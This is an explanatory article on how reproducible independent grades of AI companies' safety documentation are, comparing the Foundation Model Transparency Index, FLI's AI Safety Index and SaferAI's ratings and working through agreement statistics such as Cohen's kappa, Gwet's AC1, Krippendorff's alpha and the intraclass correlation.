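# Inter-rater agreement and reproducibility of AI safety documentation grades

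## What does it mean for a safety documentation grade to be reproducible?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety documentation, which describes the risks of those models and the precautions the companies take. Several independent groups score this documentation against a list of criteria and publish the result as a number or letter grade. A grade is reproducible if an outside team that repeated the whole procedure, including the search for evidence, would arrive at the same grade.

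A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes what a single model can do, where it fails, which safety tests the developer ran and which safeguards it added. A safety framework is a company-wide policy in which the company promises to identify, measure and limit severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve companies with such a policy, under names such as "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy". "Transparency report" has two meanings. In one academic index, it is a company's answers to the index's questions. In California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, it is a public summary of a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and mitigations, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead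 US Regulator of AI* by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

That academic index is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 items on which the company discloses enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts gives nine companies letter grades in six domains. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria.

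All three projects break the verdict into indicators, single items on which a rater (a person or program) scores the company. Suppose a system card contains this invented passage: "Outside experts tested the model for biological risk before release. They found no significant uplift, and we have added further safeguards." Uplift means help in causing harm beyond what a person could manage without the model.

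A presence indicator measures whether the company discloses something at all, such as whether the card mentions outside testing before release. The card does mention it. An adequacy indicator measures whether the disclosure is good or detailed enough, such as whether a reader could judge from the card how thorough the outside tests were. Raters may disagree on that question because the passage gives neither the experts' names nor their methods.

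Small changes in wording move an item from one type towards the other. One FMTI indicator covers disclosure of the external entities that evaluated the model before release, and the passage would probably fail it because it names nobody. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, has a loose wording that any statement about agreement between graders would satisfy, and a stricter one that requires a summary statistic. SaferAI's criteria fall between the types. Stelling and colleagues describe them as covering the presence of commitments and not their quality, but the scale runs from "barely acknowledged" at 10% through "moderately addressed" at 50%, so a rater still has to judge how full a commitment is. The rater is judging whether the text is adequate, though not whether the process behind it works.

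### From document to grade

Two teams can grade the same documents differently because they chose different indicators, and even one team may change its indicators between editions. For the 2025 edition of the FMTI, Wan and colleagues left 9 of the 100 indicators from 2024 unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some requirements stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between the two editions. Some of that fall reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but no longer does. To work out how much of the 18-point fall came from changes in disclosure and how much from changes in the indicators, someone would have to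 score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators as well.

The next step is gathering evidence, and the projects differ in what they include. SaferAI's first edition used every public document, including system cards and research. The current one uses only frameworks, partly because companies vary so widely in how much they publish. FLI's staff collected public material up to 3 June 2026 and added a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The date of the assessment also matters. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI had closed its assessment, so a team repeating the exercise that spring would have graded a different text.

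Even when graders agree on which sources count, they can miss relevant information. Inconsistent labels can make it harder to find: Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, counted 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from the sharing site Hugging Face. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. For six companies that had not submitted reports, the FMTI team searched public sources by hand, while an AI agent searched under the same source constraints. On average, per company, the agent missed relevant information that the people had found for 8 indicators, and found more than the people for 13. The two searches therefore produced unequal evidence on about a fifth of the indicators. The share of scores affected is presumably smaller, because the agent also returned irrelevant material that people had to remove,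 and extra evidence does not always change a score.

The FMTI team uses dual coding, in which two members score every item separately before comparing scores. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four parts of the rubric and another scored the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, so they started from an existing score instead of scoring independently. FLI's experts read prepared evidence sheets and give one letter grade per domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit. Under any of these methods, competent readers can disagree about ambiguous prose. SaferAI scores "we may consider" lower than "we will", but many sentences fall between the two, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that "reasonable evaluators might disagree" about whether a passage meets a checklist item.

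Reconciliation is the discussion in which raters settle differences between their scores. FMTI raters talk until they agree on one score, and SaferAI's researchers talked until disagreements were minimal. The discussion catches mistakes, such as a rater overlooking a footnote, but it also makes the outcome depend on who took part. A different pair with the same initial disagreement might settle it the other way. FLI has no comparable step. It averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

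In the FMTI's company response stage, each company sees its draft scores and may contest them or disclose more. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points (19 for AI21 Labs), nearly a quarter of the final average of 40.69. An outside team that used only what was public beforehand would have given scores well below the official ones. If a team approached the companies, its scores would depend on how much effort the companies put into responding a second time.

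The last step in grading is to combine the scores. The FMTI team adds up points. SaferAI takes an average, weighted by its researchers' view of what matters most. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, averages the domains, and converts the result into a letter. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI's average was 2.28, which gave it a C, down from a C+ the winter before. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the US grade-point scale. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, one reviewer raising one domain by one step (0.3) would have lifted the average by 0.3 ÷ 42, or about 0.007. Three or four such changes among the 42 grades would have kept the C+. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so each grade counted for more, and fewer changes might have been enough.

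### Agreement, consistency, reproducibility and validity

People often confuse four properties when they call a grade reliable. To help separate them, suppose two raters, Ann and Bo, score the invented passage for adequacy on a scale like SaferAI's.

The easiest part of reproducibility to measure is whether raters give the same grade to the same evidence. Ann and Bo disagree, for example, if they read the same passage in a model card and Ann gives it 25% because the card names no experts, while Bo gives it 50% because it reports a result. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of how developers and outside groups report evaluations, volunteers scored 390 items twice, independently, and the scores were identical on 85.4% of them. Some of those matches would have happened by chance.

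Consistency over time means that one rater gives the same passage the same grade on different occasions. Ann gives the passage 25% in March. She then reads thirty more system cards, most of them vaguer, and in September she gives the same passage 50%. This drift is awkward for an index meant to track progress from year to year, because a change in the rater looks like a change in the company. Drift can also happen within a single round. Wan and colleagues note that a few scores changed during the company response stage because the team was standardising its criteria across companies.

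Reproducibility covers the whole grading procedure, including the search for documents. Suppose Ann and Bo agree perfectly on a grade of 25%. A second team, working independently, finds a page on the testing organisation's website that gives the testers' names, number and methods, and it grades the company 75%. Both teams may have scored the evidence they had correctly, but their grades differ because only the second team found that page.

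In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the engineering quality of 30 public code repositories for AI agents and turned the ratings into levels. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Naik and colleagues have not yet validated their levels, and code repositories differ from system cards, but the results suggest that high agreement on the same evidence is a poor guide to whether grades will hold when someone else gathers the evidence.

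SaferAI publishes a quotation, its reasoning and a score for each of its 780 company-criterion pairs, which Stelling and colleagues present as a way for outsiders to verify and replicate the ratings. This lets outsiders check the scoring very well but helps them less in repeating the search for evidence, though that search is almost trivial because SaferAI grades a single document per company. FLI gathers news reports, survey answers and benchmark results, so an outsider repeating its work could much more easily end up with different evidence.

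A grade is valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track, which most readers will take to be actual safety. Suppose that the outside experts in the passage had two days with an early version of the model, and that the developer retrained it before release. The passage is still literally true, so Ann and Bo both give it full marks on the presence indicator for outside testing. Ann gives the same mark six months later, and so does an outside team that finds only the same card. Agreement, consistency and reproducibility are all perfect, but everyone has the wrong idea of how well the released model was tested.

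Raters can agree on a grade that doesn't reflect a company's actual safety practice. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining danger thresholds while setting them too high to catch anything. They also cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Raters could agree completely on how well that promise was worded. Every careful rater will also give a low mark to a company with strong internal practice but sparse documents.

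If an indicator has a right answer and Ann marks yes where Bo marks no, one of them is wrong. Low agreement is therefore evidence against a grade's validity, but high agreement does not settle whether the grade is valid.

Validity also depends on what a grader claims to measure. The FMTI measures disclosure, and a score of 95 could measure it very well without bearing on how dangerous the company's models are. Press coverage tends to blur this distinction. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) presented the FLI grades as a safety ranking with Anthropic on top. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, went further and, based on a C+, called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was more careful. Although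 its headline said transparency had plummeted, the Brazilian magazine explained that the FMTI measures disclosure and that the drop should be read with caution because the criteria had changed.

Lawmakers now rely on the documents too. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A low SaferAI score carries no fine, but an official deciding whether a company kept to its framework must interpret the same "may consider"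 and "as appropriate" as a SaferAI researcher.

Private auditors will soon face that task too. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported in December that the White House's SI Force, a body set up to oversee advanced AI, had given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also reported that two of three bills before Congress would rely on independent verification organisations. If two auditors would reach different verdicts on the same framework, a company's compliance would depend partly on which one it hired.

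## How is agreement between graders measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same score. For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), two researchers independently scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Their scores matched on 852 of the 1,000 items, so percent agreement was 85.2%. Percent agreement is meaningful only if it is calculated from the scores raters gave before they reconciled their differences.

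Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it counts matches that happen by chance. Two raters who tossed a coin for each indicator would agree on about half of them. If they instead awarded points at random to about a third of the indicators, roughly the share that companies earn, they would agree on about 55%. An agreement rate of 85% is therefore less impressive than it looks, by an amount that depends on how often the raters award points.

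### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater awarded the same number of points but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

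Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67. Their paper gives only the totals, not the number of items on which both researchers awarded the point, so the table below shows one reconstructed set of counts that reproduces both published figures.

| | Researcher B: point | Researcher B: no point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A: point | 266 | 74 | 340 |
| Researcher A: no point | 74 | 586 | 660 |
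| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Each researcher awards a point on 34% of items. By chance, both would award it on 0.34 × 0.34 = 11.6% of items and both would withhold it on 0.66 × 0.66 = 43.6%. Chance agreement is the sum, 55.1%. Kappa is then (0.852 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) = 0.67. Chance would have produced about 551 matches, leaving 449 possible matches beyond chance, and the researchers reached 301 of those.

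Other tables also fit the published figures. If researcher A had awarded 370 points and researcher B 310, the 148 disagreements would split 104 to 44, and kappa would still round to 0.67. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether one researcher was more generous than the other. This matters for the final grade because careless slips tend to cancel out when a company's points are added up, but generosity does not.

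In the reconstruction, when one researcher awarded a point, the other did too 78% of the time (2 × 266 out of 2 × 266 + 148), and when one withheld a point, the other did too 89% of the time. The researchers agreed more consistently that a company had failed to disclose something than that it had disclosed enough.

### The margin of error

Another 1,000 items of the same kind would have given a slightly different value from 0.67. A common approximation for the standard error of this estimate is √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/N) / (1 − pₑ), where N is the number of items. For the 2023 scores this is √(0.852 × 0.148 / 1,000) / 0.449, or about 0.025. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.72.

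The true interval is wider, because the formula treats the 1,000 scores as independent when they are grouped by company, with 100 scores for each of ten companies. Bommasani and colleagues found that disagreements usually arose because one researcher had missed relevant information or because the two had interpreted an indicator differently. A researcher who misses one long page in a company's documentation may get several of that company's indicators wrong. An ambiguous indicator can lead the researchers to disagree about all ten companies.

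Survey statisticians use a "design effect" to estimate how much correlation within blocks increases the variance of a result. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the block size and ρ is the correlation between items in a block. The published paper gives no value for ρ. If it were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, and the 1,000 scores would carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. The interval would then run from roughly 0.55 to 0.79.

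A team that has the individual scores could use the bootstrap instead of guessing ρ. The bootstrap recalculates the coefficient on many random resamples of the data. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which measures agreement between two AI models labelling research papers, bases its intervals on 2,000 such resamples. For an index like the FMTI, each resample would have to draw whole companies rather than single items, and ten companies is a small number to draw from.

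### When almost every answer is the same

Kappa also depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common each answer is. Suppose two researchers score three companies on 100 indicators each and agree on 90 for each company, which is about the rate the FMTI team reached in 2025. In the ten disagreements per company, each researcher awards five points that the other does not. The companies differ only in how many points they earn.

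| Items earning a point | Both award | Both withhold | Disagreements | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 14% | 9 | 81 | 10 | 75.9% | 0.58 |
| 95% | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The lower two rows are realistic, because in the 2025 edition Wan and colleagues gave 14 points to both xAI and Midjourney and 95 to IBM. A project that published a separate kappa for each company could therefore report worse-than-chance agreement on its most transparent company, even if its raters agreed there as often as anywhere else.

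The negative value is correct, though, and it is informative. In the bottom row, each researcher withheld five points, but for entirely different items. Both would report a total of 95, so the disagreement doesn't matter to a reader who only wants the total, but a reader who wants to know which five things the company keeps secret would get a different list from each researcher.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and usually cite a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti for it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a task much like grading safety documentation. Three evaluators read reports of 57 clinical trials and recorded, among other things, whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. One evaluator classified all 57 as randomising individuals, another 53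 and the third 51. Observed agreement was 0.842, but kappa was 0.042.

Kappa can also be low in AI evaluations when raters agree on almost every case. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026), two raters graded the public materials of AI models that analyse satellite images. On one item they agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00. With a single disagreement on a yes-or-no item, kappa is zero only when one rater gives every model the same mark. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), three AI models graded research plans and agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a plan raised ethical problems. Kappa was below 0.25 because almost none of the plans raised any.

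Kappa is undefined when both raters give the same single answer to every item, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides by zero. This happens by design in one part of *Whose Safety?*, so the paper reports percent agreement there, along with another coefficient described below.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that uses social media comments to track harms from AI, two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged the vast majority of it correct, yet kappa was exactly zero in some subsets. The study therefore reports percent agreement beside kappa and treats the kappa values as artificially low.

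*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 cases of commercial recommendation. The stage matched in 95.1% of cases but kappa was 0.29, and the study calls kappa the more honest figure. The counts support this, because more than 96% of each company's failures fell in stage 1, so a high match rate was nearly guaranteed. Among the cases where either company's models failed outside stage 1, fewer than one in five can have matched.

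For safety documentation, the choice between percent agreement and kappa depends on what a reader wants from the grade. Percent agreement estimates how many of a company's marks a second rater would change. Kappa estimates how well the raters can separate passes from failures, and it becomes very unstable when either is rare. The four counts in the two-by-two table are enough to calculate both, as well as the separate agreement rates for points awarded and points withheld. *Reliability of the PEDro scale*, a study of raters grading the quality of trial reports, includes a figure of that kind because the researchers expected problems with kappa.

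### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient, AC1, that prevalence affects much less. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no items the estimate is

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the share of all marks, from both raters together, that are a yes. This can never exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as the answers become more lopsided, whereas kappa's estimate grows. For the three invented companies above, AC1 is 0.80, 0.87 and 0.89. For the reconstructed 2023 FMTI table it is 0.73, a little above kappa.

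AC1 suits presence indicators that nearly every company passes or nearly every company fails. Zec and colleagues got an AC1 of 0.881 where kappa was 0.042, and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. Their table needs careful reading, because it gives raw agreement as 0.842, and a coefficient that subtracts chance should not be higher than raw agreement. Judging by the published counts, 0.842 appears to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed. AC1 starts from the average agreement between pairs of evaluators, which would be nearer 0.89.

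Reporting only AC1 can hide disagreement that a company or regulator might care about, so the advice to use it everywhere goes too far. In the 95-point example, AC1 is 0.89 even though the researchers did not agree on a single failure. Another fix, the prevalence-adjusted kappa in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), has a similar drawback because it depends only on observed agreement. For yes-or-no items it equals 2pₒ − 1, so it is 0.80 for all three companies and adds no information beyond the 90% observed agreement.

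### Weighted kappa for ordered scales

SaferAI's percentages and FLI's letter grades have an order, and ordinary kappa ignores it. A rater who gives 25% where a colleague gives 50% counts as just as wrong as one who gives 100%. Weighted kappa makes large disagreements cost more than small ones:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose Ann and Bo grade the same 100 criteria, and each gives 30 weak, 40 middling and 30 strong grades. They agree on 80 criteria and are one step apart on the other 20. Cy and Dee give the same number of each grade and also agree on 80, but on the other 20, one says weak and the other says strong. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 for both pairs.

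With quadratic weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the distance, so one step has a penalty of 1 and two steps have a penalty of 4. By chance, 48% of the criteria would be one step apart and 18% two steps apart, for an expected penalty of 0.48 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.20 per criterion. Ann and Bo's actual penalty is 0.20, so their weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20/1.20 = 0.83. Cy and Dee's penalty is 0.80, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.33. With linear weights, where two steps have a penalty of 2, the kappas are 0.76 for Ann and Bo and 0.52 for Cy and Dee.

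Weighted kappa suits two raters who both score every item on an ordered scale. SaferAI could use it if a second researcher also scored the adequacy indicators. Analysts choose the weights, and quadratic weights penalise small disagreements only lightly, even when they all go in the same direction. Young and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.95 for their ordered items. Their main source of disagreement was that one rater systematically put certain models at level 3 of an access scale, while the other sometimes put them at level 2. An outside team that graded like the first rater would publish higher scores than one that graded like the second, but this difference would barely lower the coefficient. The raters found the problem by looking at their disagreements, and they clarified the boundary between the levels before dividing up the remaining models.

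Weighting kappa does not solve the prevalence problem either. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) studied software that extracts the reasoning from court judgments. Its ratings of how well-formed the summaries were matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11 with either kind of weight because most of the ratings were the same number.

### Krippendorff's alpha for panels with gaps

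Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both scored everything. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups but expects the same number of scores for each item. Real panels are messier: some of FLI's seven reviewers, for example, did not grade every domain. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters and with missing scores:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement among scores given to the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the scores were pooled and paired at random. For each item, the calculation compares every pair of raters who scored it. If three of four raters award a point and one withholds it, three of the six pairs disagree. An item with only one score has no pairs and is excluded, and a reviewer who skipped a domain contributes no pairs for that domain. For ordered grades, the squared distance between the two grades replaces the yes-or-no measure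 of disagreement, as in weighted kappa.

With two raters and no missing ratings, alpha and kappa are nearly equal. For the reconstructed FMTI table, alpha is also 0.67. Alpha shares kappa's weakness and is about −0.05 for the invented 95-point company. In *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting text, alpha failed when the researchers calculated it separately for passages that raters nearly always redacted and passages that they nearly always left alone. A grading project that calculated alpha for each indicator would have the same problem with every indicator that almost all companies pass.

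### Intraclass correlation for averaged grades

When a project publishes an average of several raters' scores, readers mostly want to know how stable the average is. Whether any two raters gave the same grade matters less. The intraclass correlation (ICC) addresses this by splitting the variation in scores into real differences between companies and differences between raters:

ICC for one rater = B / (B + W)

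ICC for the average of k raters = B / (B + W/k)

B is the variance between companies and W is the variance among raters grading the same company. Suppose companies truly differ with a standard deviation of 0.6 grade points, and reviewers of the same company also differ by 0.6. B and W are then both 0.36, so the ICC for a single reviewer is 0.50. For the average of seven reviewers, it is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36/7), or 0.88. The average is much more reliable than a single reviewer's grade, even though the reviewers disagree just as much.

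How high the ICC should be depends on how the grades will be used. *Reliability of the PEDro scale* uses minimums of 0.70 for comparing groups and 0.90 for judging individual cases. By that standard, the imaginary panel could compare American with Chinese developers, but its ICC would be just below the minimum for grading a single company.

The ICC depends on whether it is calculated for a single rater or for the average of several. *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, a review for which two people coded every study, reports an ICC of 0.923 for numerical data, calculated for the mean of both coders. This is the right choice when the published number rests on both people's work, but it would overstate reliability for a project in which two raters scored a sample and one scored the rest. The ICC also depends on whether a constant difference between raters counts as disagreement.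 If one reviewer always grades half a point lower than the others, a "consistency" ICC ignores the difference because the ranking stays the same, while an "absolute agreement" ICC counts it. Absolute agreement is the right measure for FLI's letter grades, because one harsh reviewer can pull an average below a cut-off.

The ICC also depends on how much the companies differ, much as kappa depends on prevalence. If the same seven reviewers graded just as carefully, but the companies' true standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the ICC of the reviewers' average grade would fall from 0.88 to 0.64.

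The 2023 FMTI shows the reverse, since its kappa of 0.67 on single items is compatible with very stable company totals. Suppose each of the roughly 15 disagreements per company was equally likely to favour either researcher, independently of the others. The two researchers' totals for a company would then typically differ by about 4 points (the square root of 14.8). Company scores ranged from 12 to 54, with a standard deviation of 14.2, so the ICC for one researcher's total would be about 0.96. The totals would be less stable if one researcher was systematically more generous or if disagreements clustered by company.

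### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Bommasani and colleagues describe their kappa of 0.67 as "substantial agreement", citing labels that the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. A kappa below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Researchers in many fields use these labels, often without further comment. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify shoulder fractures, uses the bands because they are well recognised in orthopaedics but says that they are arbitrary.

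The cut-offs are conventions, and grades with a kappa of 0.61 are not meaningfully better than grades with a kappa of 0.60. Researchers also use different cut-offs. Zec and colleagues cite Landis and Koch for the rule that a kappa under 0.4 indicates discordance, but 0.35 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's original scale. In *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, an ICC is "good" from 0.75, so 0.67 would be only "moderate".

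The labels also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders got a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 from the same diagnoses, so their agreement was "moderate" by one formula and "substantial" by the other. The gap is wider for the invented company with 95 points, where agreement is "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. A project that chooses its coefficient after seeing the data therefore has a lot of control over which label it gets.

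Gwet also objected that a coefficient has a margin of error, so its label should be one that the data support with 95% confidence, not simply the band the estimate falls in. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* applies this rule. With the simple calculation's standard error of 0.025, the FMTI's 0.67 passes this test and remains "substantial". A correlation of 0.05 within companies widens the margin, so the probability that the true value is above 0.60 is a little under 90%, and the label drops to "moderate".

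Even when a label such as "substantial agreement" is justified, it does not show whether a difference between two companies' scores is reliable. In the 2023 index, OpenAI scored one point higher than Stability AI. The two researchers had initially disagreed on about 15 indicators per company, so their totals for a single company would typically have differed by about 4 points even if neither graded more generously than the other. The label is therefore no reason to believe that OpenAI was more transparent than Stability AI.

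## How often do two researchers agree on whether a company has disclosed something?

In all three editions of the FMTI, pairs of researchers scored the companies' disclosures. The pairs gave the same score about 85% of the time in 2023 (Bommasani et al.) and 2024 (Bommasani, Klyman et al., *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*), and 89% of the time in 2025 (Wan et al.).

| Edition | Companies | Items scored twice | Disagreements | Agreement | Disagreements per company | Cohen's kappa |
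|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 14.8 | 0.67 (published) |
| 2024 | 14 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 14.7 | about 0.70 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 13 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 10.6 | 0.75 to 0.78 (estimate) |

The 2024 and 2025 teams give percent agreement but no kappa in their scoring sections. Estimating kappa also requires the share of items on which each researcher awarded a point, and the estimates above assume that this share was the same for both researchers. If that share was 58%, the average final score in 2024, chance agreement would be 51.3% and kappa 0.70. Any share between 42% and 58% gives a kappa of 0.70 or 0.71 for 2024.

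It matters more for 2025. The researchers scored before the companies responded, and the response stage raised the average by 9.71 points to 40.69, so the first scores must have averaged about 31. If 31% of points were awarded, kappa is 0.75, and the final 41% gives 0.78. The lower estimate is probably closer. The same shortcut applied to 2023, with that year's final average of 37, gives 0.68 against the published 0.67. Even if the same researcher had awarded the point in all 138 of the 2025 disagreements, kappa would rise by less than 0.01.

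### Two colleagues with one file of evidence

These rates show how often two members of the same team, which also wrote the indicators, read the same evidence the same way. In 2023 the team searched for what companies had made public by 15 September. Each researcher then recorded a score of 0 or 1, its sources and a written justification. In 2024 the companies wrote reports that addressed each indicator. In 2025 seven companies did so, and the team compiled reports for the other six.

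Two researchers can agree because both are missing the same evidence. Some documents from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek existed only in Chinese, and one Chinese-speaking author annotated the relevant indicators. If that author missed a passage, both researchers would have scored the item 0 and the team would have counted a match. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that searching in English may account for some of the difference between American companies and the rest. The agreement rate also doesn't reflect differences between the human team's search and the AI agent's.

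Who compiles the evidence could affect a company's score much more than who grades it. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, and those whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. Part of the gap must come from the reports themselves, since a company can reveal facts that no search would find. On 59% of the "upstream" indicators, which cover resources such as training data and computing power, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

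The companies that declined to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can earn only by publishing something anyone could find, such as the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work). Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned two of the six, for a change log and terms of use. On the remaining four, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, or 65% against 38%. That is nearly as wide as the overall gap, so much of the difference between the two groups probably comes from the companies themselves rather than from the reports. Four indicators and 13 companies are too few to be sure.

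### Why agreement rose in 2025

The rise from 85.3% to 89.4% could be partly due to chance. If the scores were independent, the 95% interval for the 4.1-point increase would run from about 1.6 to 6.6 points. If scores for the same company had a correlation of 0.05, which is a guess, it would run from −2 to 10 points. But the 2023 and 2024 rates are almost identical, which is slight evidence that the rate does not vary that much.

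The choice of companies probably explains part of the rise in agreement, perhaps more than half. Two researchers have little to disagree about when a company publishes almost nothing or almost everything, and the 2025 edition had more companies of both kinds. IBM scored 95, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored between 14 and 18, while the 2024 scores ran from 33 to 85. If two researchers scattered each company's final number of points over the indicators at random, they would agree on 55% of items for the average company in 2024 and 62% in 2025. The real researchers closed about 67% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement in 2024. If they had closed the same share in 2025, they would have agreed on 87.8% of items, which accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.1 percentage points of the rise.

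The new indicators may account for the rest. Of the 100 indicators, 91 were new or had changed. Earlier editions had no clear standard for whether outsiders could reproduce a company's evaluations, for example, while the 2025 edition requires the company to publish its code and prompts, which a scorer can check without much interpretation. The team also gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and answers became more alike across companies. Many answers also acknowledged that the company does not disclose the information, as Amazon's did on 33 indicators and Google's on 30, which leaves scorers little to disagree about.

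Some of the changes made scoring harder. Many indicators now ask for a company's five largest sources of something without specifying how to rank them, and the team was lenient about which method companies used. A company can also earn a point for information it lacks if it says so and names the outside party that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the contract. Scorers could easily disagree about whether a company has been clear enough.

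Separate agreement rates for new and unchanged indicators would help show whether the rewriting worked. The nine unchanged indicators would not be enough alone, because they produced only 117 scores in 2025, compared with 715 for the 55 new ones. In 117 scores, the team would expect about 12 disagreements at the new rate and 17 at the old one, a difference too small to detect reliably.

Practice is a weaker explanation. The 2024 paper's seven authors all worked on the 2023 and 2025 editions too. If experience made scorers agree more, it should have helped most between 2023 and 2024, when the indicators and the thresholds for a point stayed the same. But agreement rose by only 0.1 points. By 2025 the team had replaced or altered most of the indicators it had practised on. Experience may still have helped indirectly, by showing the team which wordings caused trouble.

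The comparison between 2023 and 2024 also suggests that most disagreements were about how to interpret an indicator, and that agreement may not depend mainly on how well the evidence is organised. In 2023, some disagreements arose because one researcher had overlooked a source. Bommasani and colleagues expected scoring to be less subjective in 2024, because companies would write reports that addressed each indicator directly. These reports should have removed most of the oversights, yet agreement hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect, since six of the 14 companies were new and companies had good reason to submit borderline material.

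### Using disagreements to rewrite the criteria

Wang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores, and rewrote criteria on which scorers disagreed.

This is a sensible way to improve a rubric, but it makes an agreement rate hard to interpret. If the team counts disagreements before the rewrite, the rate describes criteria it did not use for the final grades. If the team counts them afterwards, the rate is inflated, because the scorers have already discussed the passages and the team chose the new wording to fit them.

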